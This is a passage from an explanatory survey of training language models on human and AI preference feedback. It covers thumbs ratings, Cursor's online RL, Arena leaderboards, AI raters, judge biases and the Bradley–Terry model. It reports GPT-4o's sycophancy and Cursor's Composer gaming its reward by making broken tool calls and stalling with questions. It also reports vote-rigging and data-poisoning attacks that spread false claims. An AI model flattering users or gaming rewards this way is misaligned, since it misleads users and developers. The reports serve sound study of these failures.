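The other accounts don't quite agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback but described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training, not a new one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "the last couple of" updates sycophantic, which included the March version the company had just restored. The reward added in April therefore can't explain all of the sycophancy.

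Still, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings plausibly contributed to the model's sycophancy, since raters in laboratory studies also tend to favour agreeable answers. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which largely reflect the same approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

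It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is difficult to measure. The obvious candidate for a measure is return visits. At Meta, users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, but people who already like a product will both react and return. Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard to predict from particular responses. Returning also doesn't show that the product did someone good. The sycophantic version scored well on daily returns. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappy people may use it more.

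### Feedback from programmers

Users' reactions are better evidence when they can find out whether the answer was any good. Programmers often can, because they run the code. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company turns these decisions directly into rewards, without a reward model. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

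$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless that chance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together these figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Even recording a rejection involves some guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer does anything other than press Tab, or doesn't press it within ten seconds. This imitation can therefore record a rejection when the programmer was only reading slowly or answering the phone.

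By March 2026, Cursor was also using user reactions to train Composer, its agent for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects reactions to the current model, trains on them, tests the result and releases it. This keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In A/B tests, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

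Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because people trying to get work done complain. That seems right for broken code, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot that praises a bad business plan, because the user may be pleased for months before finding out the plan is bad.

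Edits contain more information than acceptances because they include the correction. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected edits from developers at Tencent Cloud. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and then takes the code now between them. An AI model trims this code to a sensible length for a suggestion, and the code model learns to produce the trimmed version. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that programmers leave correct code because they are responsible for it, which is reasonable but not always true.

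### Learning from the next message

Most chatbot users never click a feedback button, but many send another message. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to score these messages that takes little computation. The method uses keywords to detect dissatisfaction, and counts a complaint or a repeated preference against the previous response. The score updates a user profile that helps the system choose which remembered preferences to apply.

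*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses users' follow-up messages to train a model without keywords or a reward model. For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "yes" but adds a sentence, and the user objects. The method calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once given the original conversation and once with the objection included in the prompt. The extra words are less probable when the objection is included, so training makes them less probable in future.

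The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 logged conversations with ChatGPT models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the approval of the user in the conversation. It could therefore have the same weakness as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the model tends to give in, training could teach it to give in sooner.

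One remedy is to combine users' messages with an outcome outside the conversation. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, reward an agent for recommendations that match purchases and train it on instructions that shoppers give as they shop. They report better recommendations on logs from a real shop. Purchases are easy to verify, but they are also what the shop wants, and customers can regret them.

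### Public arenas and manipulated votes

Anyone can compare chatbots on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these evaluations by June 2026. By then, Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed analyses to AI companies and other businesses.

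The votes produce a public ranking, but developers also use them to improve models. NVIDIA has used Arena votes in its RLHF data, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, states that it shares conversations with companies testing unreleased models to help them improve. LMArena described its leaderboard as showing which models people "genuinely prefer". Its visitors choose their own prompts, but some probably come to test chatbots rather than to get something done, and their preferences may not represent other people's.

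*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an audit of 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. A handful of companies had received far more data than others, and an undisclosed policy had let them test many variants privately and publish only the best. If a company tests ten equally good variants, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky. Arena's current policy openly allows every company to test several variants, and it treats the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. These votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having had more chances to fit a model to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

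People can also vote dishonestly. In simulations using about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Feedback inside products can be manipulated too. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed on small models that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could make a model repeat false claims to all users. They mixed the attacker's votes into a dataset of about 2,000 examples, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against a large company's data and filters.

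### Consent

Paid raters know that their judgements are for training, while users usually agree to this use through terms of service. Han and colleagues cite such terms as their basis for analysing Meta's conversations, along with an internal review and the removal of identifying details. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site may publish conversations in research datasets or share them with AI companies, after removing identifying details, and advises visitors to leave out anything sensitive. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* from 2025 also warned that outside AI providers may access and use personal information that visitors share.

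People can agree to such terms without intending to train a model. A person who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button at least intends to give feedback, but someone who writes "no, shorter" is only talking to the chatbot. Removing names also protects privacy less when the conversation itself is intimate. Meta's heart reactions were concentrated in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, so a dataset built from them will contain a lot of material that people would least expect a company to reuse.

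## Comparisons from AI raters

A developer who can't afford paid raters and has no product with many users can ask a language model to make the comparisons. This AI rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks one, following written instructions much as a contractor would. It costs little and can apply new instructions to a whole dataset at once. But a reward model fitted to its choices learns to predict those choices, so it captures human preferences only to the extent that the AI rater's choices match them.

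### From two options to one label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) turned the comparison into a multiple-choice question. The rater's prompt contains the conversation, one principle to judge by, and two candidate replies labelled (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". Under one of the principles, the rater is asked to choose the less harmful reply, favouring the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A few worked examples come first to show the model the format.

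The developer can read the probabilities the AI rater gives to the two options as its next token, without having it write an answer. Suppose they are 0.56 for A and 0.24 for B, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other continuations. Dividing the probabilities for A and B by their total of 0.80 gives 0.7 and 0.3. This soft label preserves the rater's uncertainty, so the reward model learns to give A a 70% chance of winning instead of 100%.

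Soft labels help only if the rater is well calibrated. For example, when it gives a probability of 0.7, it should be right about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found their rater reasonably well calibrated on test questions they had written themselves. They also got much better results with soft labels than with labels rounded to 0 or 1.

Language models often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) counters this by collecting each judgement twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the two results. For example, suppose a rater would give the better response a 73% probability of being preferred if it ignored position, but its bias multiplies the odds of whichever response comes first by about seven. It then gives the better response 95% when that response comes first and 27% when it comes second.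 The average, 61%, still favours the better response but understates the difference. If a rater judges only by position, the two results average to 50%, and the reward model learns that the responses are equally good. Averaging does not correct a bias towards long responses, because their length is the same in either order.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from red-teaming comparisons to shut down sensitive conversations. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead, and to be able to change the training goal without collecting new human labels. They replaced human judgements of harm with those of a model applying a constitution, a written set of principles.

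The researchers first gave red-teaming prompts to a model trained only to be helpful, which often answered harmfully. They then told it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and write a better version, and repeated this four times for each prompt. When a user wanted to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, but its revision advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, and used it as the starting policy.

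This policy wrote two replies to each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model had generated the rest. An AI rater compared the two replies under one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. Varying the principle made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. The researchers mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both. They chose the principles on harm themselves, in what they call an ad hoc way, which leaves open whose values the rater was applying.

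They also tried letting the rater reason step by step before it answered. On 438 test comparisons, reasoning made large models considerably more accurate, bringing them close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the reasoning typically named a winner, which pushed the probability of that option close to 1, so the labels were no longer soft. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

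To solve this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, lowering anything above 60% to 60% and raising anything below 40% to 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4, so clamping limits how far apart training pushes the scores of two replies. It also discards nearly all the information about confidence, because most labels end up at one of the two limits. Even so, it worked better than a looser clamp at 20% and 80%.

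Crowdworkers then compared the resulting 52-billion-parameter policies with policies trained on human labels for harm. They judged the policies trained on AI labels less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and those policies were almost never evasive. But the test favoured the AI labels, because the crowdworkers were instructed to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who had supplied the older human labels had no such instruction and, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, had probably rewarded evasion. The result is good evidence that a written principle can replace a badly chosen question to raters, but it doesn't show whether an AI rater does better than people who answer the same question.

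Too much training on the AI labels caused a different problem. Some policies became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies on sensitive subjects. When asked whether white people are superior, one policy correctly replied that the idea was false and harmful, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen. The reward model presumably gave high scores to both condemnation and warmth without accounting for how much of either a reply needed. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies, which is much easier than retraining human raters. The change seemed to help, judging by the samples of output they read.

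### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They used public human comparisons for three tasks: Reddit summarization, with data from Stiennon and colleagues, and helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, with data from Anthropic. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train a policy based on the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

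With the best prompt for each task, the AI rater agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in the original summarisation project, but they kept only summary pairs on which the human rater reported high confidence. These pairs are probably easier than average, so on ordinary pairs the AI rater may agree with the human label less often than a second person would.

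The rater's size mattered more than most details of its prompt. Agreement on summaries fell to 74% with a smaller PaLM 2 model and to 63% with the smallest, partly because small models have a stronger position bias. Asking the rater to reason before choosing usually raised agreement by about one percentage point. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and including eight of them lowered agreement on summaries from 77% to 70%.

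The policies trained on AI labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. People preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to a fine-tuned baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-label policy's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose the AI-label policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

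The AI labels did better on harmlessness. Evaluators rated 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Anthropic's workers had been picking the more harmful reply, and their choices were noisy, so an AI rater that answers a direct question consistently might well give cleaner labels than the human ones it imitates. The evaluators also marked each reply as harmless or harmful without considering whether it was useful, so a policy could have raised its harmlessness rate by refusing more often.

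The labels did not have to be very accurate. When Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the rater, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with a larger rater. As with labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the reward model can average out random errors but not systematic ones.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They still recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a trained policy could amplify its rater's biases and harm people.

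### UltraFeedback

Low prices also let people outside the large companies build preference datasets. UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, became the template for open datasets. It contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models that varied widely in quality. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for its scores.

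Developers have to convert these marks into pairs to train on comparisons. For Zephyr, a small chatbot that also appeared in 2023, a team at Hugging Face treated the response with the highest overall mark as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, then applied DPO to the pairs. Picking the rejected response at random gives harder and more varied pairs than always taking the worst one. Tülu 3, the open recipe from 2024, kept much the same structure with GPT-4o as the rater, but added responses from the model under training, so that some of the data was on-policy.

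Nobody reads most of the labels in a dataset labelled by AI, so errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Staff at the data company Argilla noticed that some UltraFeedback responses had a scathing written critique but an overall score of 10. A processing error had turned scores of 1 into 10s, and those responses were being used in training as the preferred ones.

### Judges instead of fitted reward models

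If an AI rater can label the training data for a reward model, it could also supply the reward itself. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the AI rater reads each response that the policy writes during reinforcement learning and marks it from 1 to 10. The score is an average over all ten marks, weighted by how probable the rater finds each one:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

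If the rater gives a probability of 50% to a mark of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.7. The researchers then rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

In a direct comparison, people preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same small rater's judgements. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the rater's judgement in imitating it, and becomes outdated as the policy changes. In the helpfulness test, the rater and the starting policy were the same model, yet people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. This suggests that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

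The drawback is that training needs a language model call for every response. Comparing responses in pairs takes even more calls, because 16 responses to one prompt need 16 separate scores but form 120 possible pairs.

By 2025, developers were training models specifically to judge responses. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score, whereas a classic reward model outputs only the score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained one that writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to critique the responses, and then scores each one. Running it several times and adding up the scores gives a finer and more reliable result. Training still required preference data, because the model was rewarded when its scores agreed with a known preference. NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a later example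 of a generative reward model.

Rubrics break the judgement into smaller questions. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2025), gives each medical or scientific prompt its own weighted checklist. Suppose a checklist gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 2 for naming a drug interaction and 1 for plain language. A response that meets the first and last requirements scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The checklist makes it easy to see why a response scored well, but it can leave out what matters most, and training then won't reward the policy for including it. DeepSeek-V4 also judges its own responses by rubrics.

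Evidence that rubric judges match human preferences is still limited. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared a rubric judge with a baseline judge on ten research tasks, chosen because the two judges disagreed on them. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs. If people had no preference between the judges, a result this lopsided would still occur about 11% of the time.

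### Position, length and family resemblance

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) measured how often 50 open-weight AI raters agreed with human labels on eight sets of comparisons. They recorded the raters' verdicts with each pair shown in one order, and again averaged over both orders. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a rater's activations (the numbers passed between its layers).

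| Source of comparisons | One order | Both orders averaged | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 69.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena votes | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU safety comparisons | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
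| Anthropic's comparisons | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Averaging over both orders of the responses raised agreement by almost five percentage points overall, but lowered it on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks better. The raters were already below chance on these pairs, and averaging removed a position bias that had partly hidden their bias towards longer responses. Always picking the shorter response gets 80% of these pairs right. The pairs were designed to mislead, and the same raters had a median of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards responses that mislead the rater in this way.

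The probe's results suggest that raters often contain better information than their verdicts reflect. On LLMBar, the probe could have succeeded just by learning that shorter responses win. But after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it still reached 69% accuracy, while a control with shuffled labels stayed at 51%. They report that the probe's labels also work better for preference training. However, the gain was largest where length predicted the human label well, and the averaged verdicts did better than the probe on Anthropic's comparisons, which are noisy.

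Many of the 50 raters are weaker than the models that leading developers would use, but stronger models still show position bias. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that reversing the order of two research proposals moved frontier models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

AI raters may also favour responses from their own model family, though this is harder to measure because those responses may be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared AI and human verdicts and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, while Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, but they had too little data to establish a bias. In on-policy comparisons, both responses come from the same model, so a family preference has little effect on which one wins. It matters more in a dataset like UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated responses from many models, including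 its own.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Adding human comparisons to the AI ones does little to reduce such biases if the human comparisons are few. For example, if an AI rater prefers the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs, and people prefer it in 55% of another 500, the longer response wins 69.3% of the time in the combined data.

Using the human labels to measure the AI rater's bias works much better. The developer has the AI rater label the same 500 pairs that people judged. If it again picks the longer response 70% of the time, it does so 15 percentage points more often than people do. Subtracting 15 points from the large sample's 70% gives the human figure of 55%.

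Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to the whole DPO training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the average loss over the large AI-labelled set, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on one of the $n$ pairs that also have a human label. Where the two labels agree, the bracket is zero, so only disagreements change the result. If the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the AI-labelled set, the weight $w_i$ is needed to give more influence to pairs that the AI-labelled set's model would have been likely to write. These weights could become very uneven with long responses, so the method should work best when people label responses from the same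 model that produced the AI-labelled set.

Xia and colleagues also give a version that estimates human preference probabilities directly, without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. They tested both methods on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn conversation. Both did better than simple mixing and nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels, although some tests used labels from another model in place of human ones.

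A correction for an AI rater's bias can work on one set of pairs and fail on another. For example, a rater might overvalue length in advice and undervalue it in code. On a balanced sample the two errors cancel out and the rater looks unbiased. If the developer then selects mostly advice questions for labelling, because the reward model is least certain about them, the labels will favour longer answers. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore take the rater's biases into account when they choose which pairs to label.

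Du and colleagues model an AI rater's preference as the difference in human reward plus a deviation specific to the rater. For some pairs of responses, the two can't be told apart. If the better response is also longer, a vote for it may reflect its quality or a bias towards length. The method selects pairs that separate the two, favouring those where an error in the reward would most change the policy's behaviour. The researchers tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI raters. They measured regret, an estimate of how much a policy loses by relying on the fitted reward instead of the true one. Average regret was 29.1% lower than with a comparable method that ignored the raters' deviations when choosing pairs.

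All these methods treat the human labels as correct. They make an AI rater's labels more like those of the people sampled, including any mistakes those people share.

### Predicting votes on the web

Most tests of AI raters use judgements from people who agreed to compare responses. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, instead looked at votes people cast outside research studies. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Answers to popular questions get more votes regardless of quality, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question, using four levels of engagement.

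Four AI judges reproduced these rankings poorly. Claude's average rank correlation with the real order was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and the correlations for Llama, DeepSeek and ChatGPT were zero or slightly negative. The judges picked the top answer out of four 8% to 16% of the time, while random guessing would pick it 25% of the time. A simple predictor using a numerical summary of the text did better than any of them.

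Zhang and colleagues also asked models to write answers aimed at each level of engagement. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification when the target level was higher. On the real sites, however, votes rose with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and fell slightly with explicit reasoning.

Yet when 100 people compared AI-written answers with matched real ones, they said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60% of pairs, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93%. Votes and side-by-side choices evidently measure different things. A vote can depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it or whether it was funny, and Zhang and colleagues call votes a signal of engagement, not a measure of preference. An AI rater that fails to predict votes may therefore still predict paid comparisons fairly well, though it would be a bad guide to what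 people will read and share.

### Judging research proposals

Baig and colleagues tested AI raters on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that even experts find hard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field marked the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks.

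At first, the preference implied by one researcher's marks matched another's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher was highly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which the marks differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

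Another researcher would agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. This figure combines marks from different people, because often no single person had marked both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most of the models can't be distinguished from guessing.

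Fable 5 was more accurate, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it did very poorly on the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The models seem to have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

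A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure the best either can do. But AI raters used in training usually have to judge quickly too, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Of the models Baig and colleagues tried at several effort settings, only Fable 5 improved with more effort both at comparing proposals in pairs and at marking them one at a time.

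*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with experts on experimental work, instead of measuring agreement with researchers' opinions. It recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and AI coding assistant, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Designing successful experiments is a different skill from ranking safety proposals, many of which concern future risks that nobody can yet test. Still, the test's design shows that AI raters need not be measured only by their agreement with experts. A model may judge research well and still disagree with researchers. A reward model trained on its choices would then represent researchers' preferences poorly, even if it led to better experiments.

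## How comparisons become scores: the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score, which raters perceive with some error. Developers then find the scores that would make the raters' choices most likely.

### From hidden scores to choices

Suppose two responses to the same prompt, A and B, have hidden scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. To a rater comparing them, each seems a little better or worse than it is, by random errors $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$. The rater picks A if

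$$r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B$$

which happens when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than the score gap $r_A - r_B$. How likely that is depends on how the difference between the errors varies. If it follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

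where $A \succ B$ means that the rater prefers A. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the other direction, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

The errors can come from differences between raters or from one rater's impression varying from one occasion to the next. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes the first, treating each rater as perfectly consistent but biased, so that chance enters only through which rater judges the pair. Both accounts lead to the same formula, so a 70% preference for A could mean that every rater would choose A seven times in ten, or that 70% of raters would always choose it. With only one judgement per pair, we can't tell which is true, and the difference matters if raters hold different values.

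### Handwriting, roast pork and an axiom

The idea of noisy hidden scores goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* assumes that the perceived quality of a specimen fluctuates, following a normal distribution. If the fluctuations are equally large for every specimen, the result is almost the same as the Bradley–Terry model, with the cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic one.

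The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the logistic version in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982) writes in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from taste tests, and an early example compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive "worth" $\pi$ and set the probability of choosing A over B to $\pi_A/(\pi_A + \pi_B)$, which is the formula above with $\pi = e^r$.

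In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula without mentioning errors. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. The probability of choosing an option is then its worth divided by the total worth of all the options, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two. Christiano and colleagues used Luce's rule to justify the formula when they brought it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017.

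### Fitting the scores

Developers use maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, they minimise the average negative logarithm of that probability over $n$ comparisons:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^w$ the chosen response and $y_i^l$ the rejected one. If the network gave the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, that comparison adds 0.11 to the sum. If it gave 10%, the comparison adds 2.30, and training pushes the two scores apart nine times as hard.

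This is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, or features, written $\phi(x,y)$. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, there are 4,096 of them. The reward model's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. As Liu, Shi and Sun show, the score gap is then

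$$\eta^{\top}\big[\phi(x, y^{w}) - \phi(x, y^{l})\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the list of weights. The inputs to the regression are thus the differences between the two responses' features. There is no constant term, because swapping the responses has to turn a 70% chance into a 30% chance. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the features change along with the weights.

The features are essential because most responses appear in very few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 1.7 million votes on 130 models were enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A preference dataset typically has half as many comparisons as responses, so each response has one win or one loss. Estimating $N$ unrelated scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A reward model needs fewer because it relies on the assumption that responses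 with similar features deserve similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a simple network that takes fixed features as input recovers the true score gaps. The proof assumes that the true score varies smoothly with the features and that the raters' choices follow the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. The score gap between A and B is $\ln(8/2) = 1.39$, and the gap between B and C is $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. The gap between A and C is their sum, 2.23, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's version, which uses a normal curve, predicts 91%, and the two versions usually fit about equally well.

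Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give a more intuitive way to get the same number. They compare A and C only through their results against B. A comes out ahead if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. C comes out ahead if both results go the other way, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If we ignore the mixed results, A's probability of coming out ahead is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), again about 90%. An earlier writer claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold".

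Now suppose raters also compare A with C ten times, and A wins only 6. No set of three scores can reproduce win rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. Maximum-likelihood estimation reduces the gaps to 0.71 and 0.28, which gives predicted win rates of 67%, 57% and 73%, each 13 percentage points from the observed rate.

Such a mismatch could still be luck. Bradley describes a test for this, which compares the observed counts with the predicted ones. With only ten comparisons per pair, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if the model were correct. With a hundred comparisons per pair and the same percentages, luck would be a very poor explanation. In one of Bradley's examples, the model fitted 372 judgements of four versions of a food product well, and he reports that it usually does so in food and consumer testing. When it didn't, some of the items often had a characteristic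 that the others lacked. Chatbot responses differ in far more ways than versions of one food, but developers can seldom run this test on them because most pairs receive only one judgement.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C doesn't change the gaps between them or any predicted probability. So the comparisons can't determine where zero lies, and a negative score doesn't mean a response is bad. Thurstone chose one specimen as the zero point of the scale.

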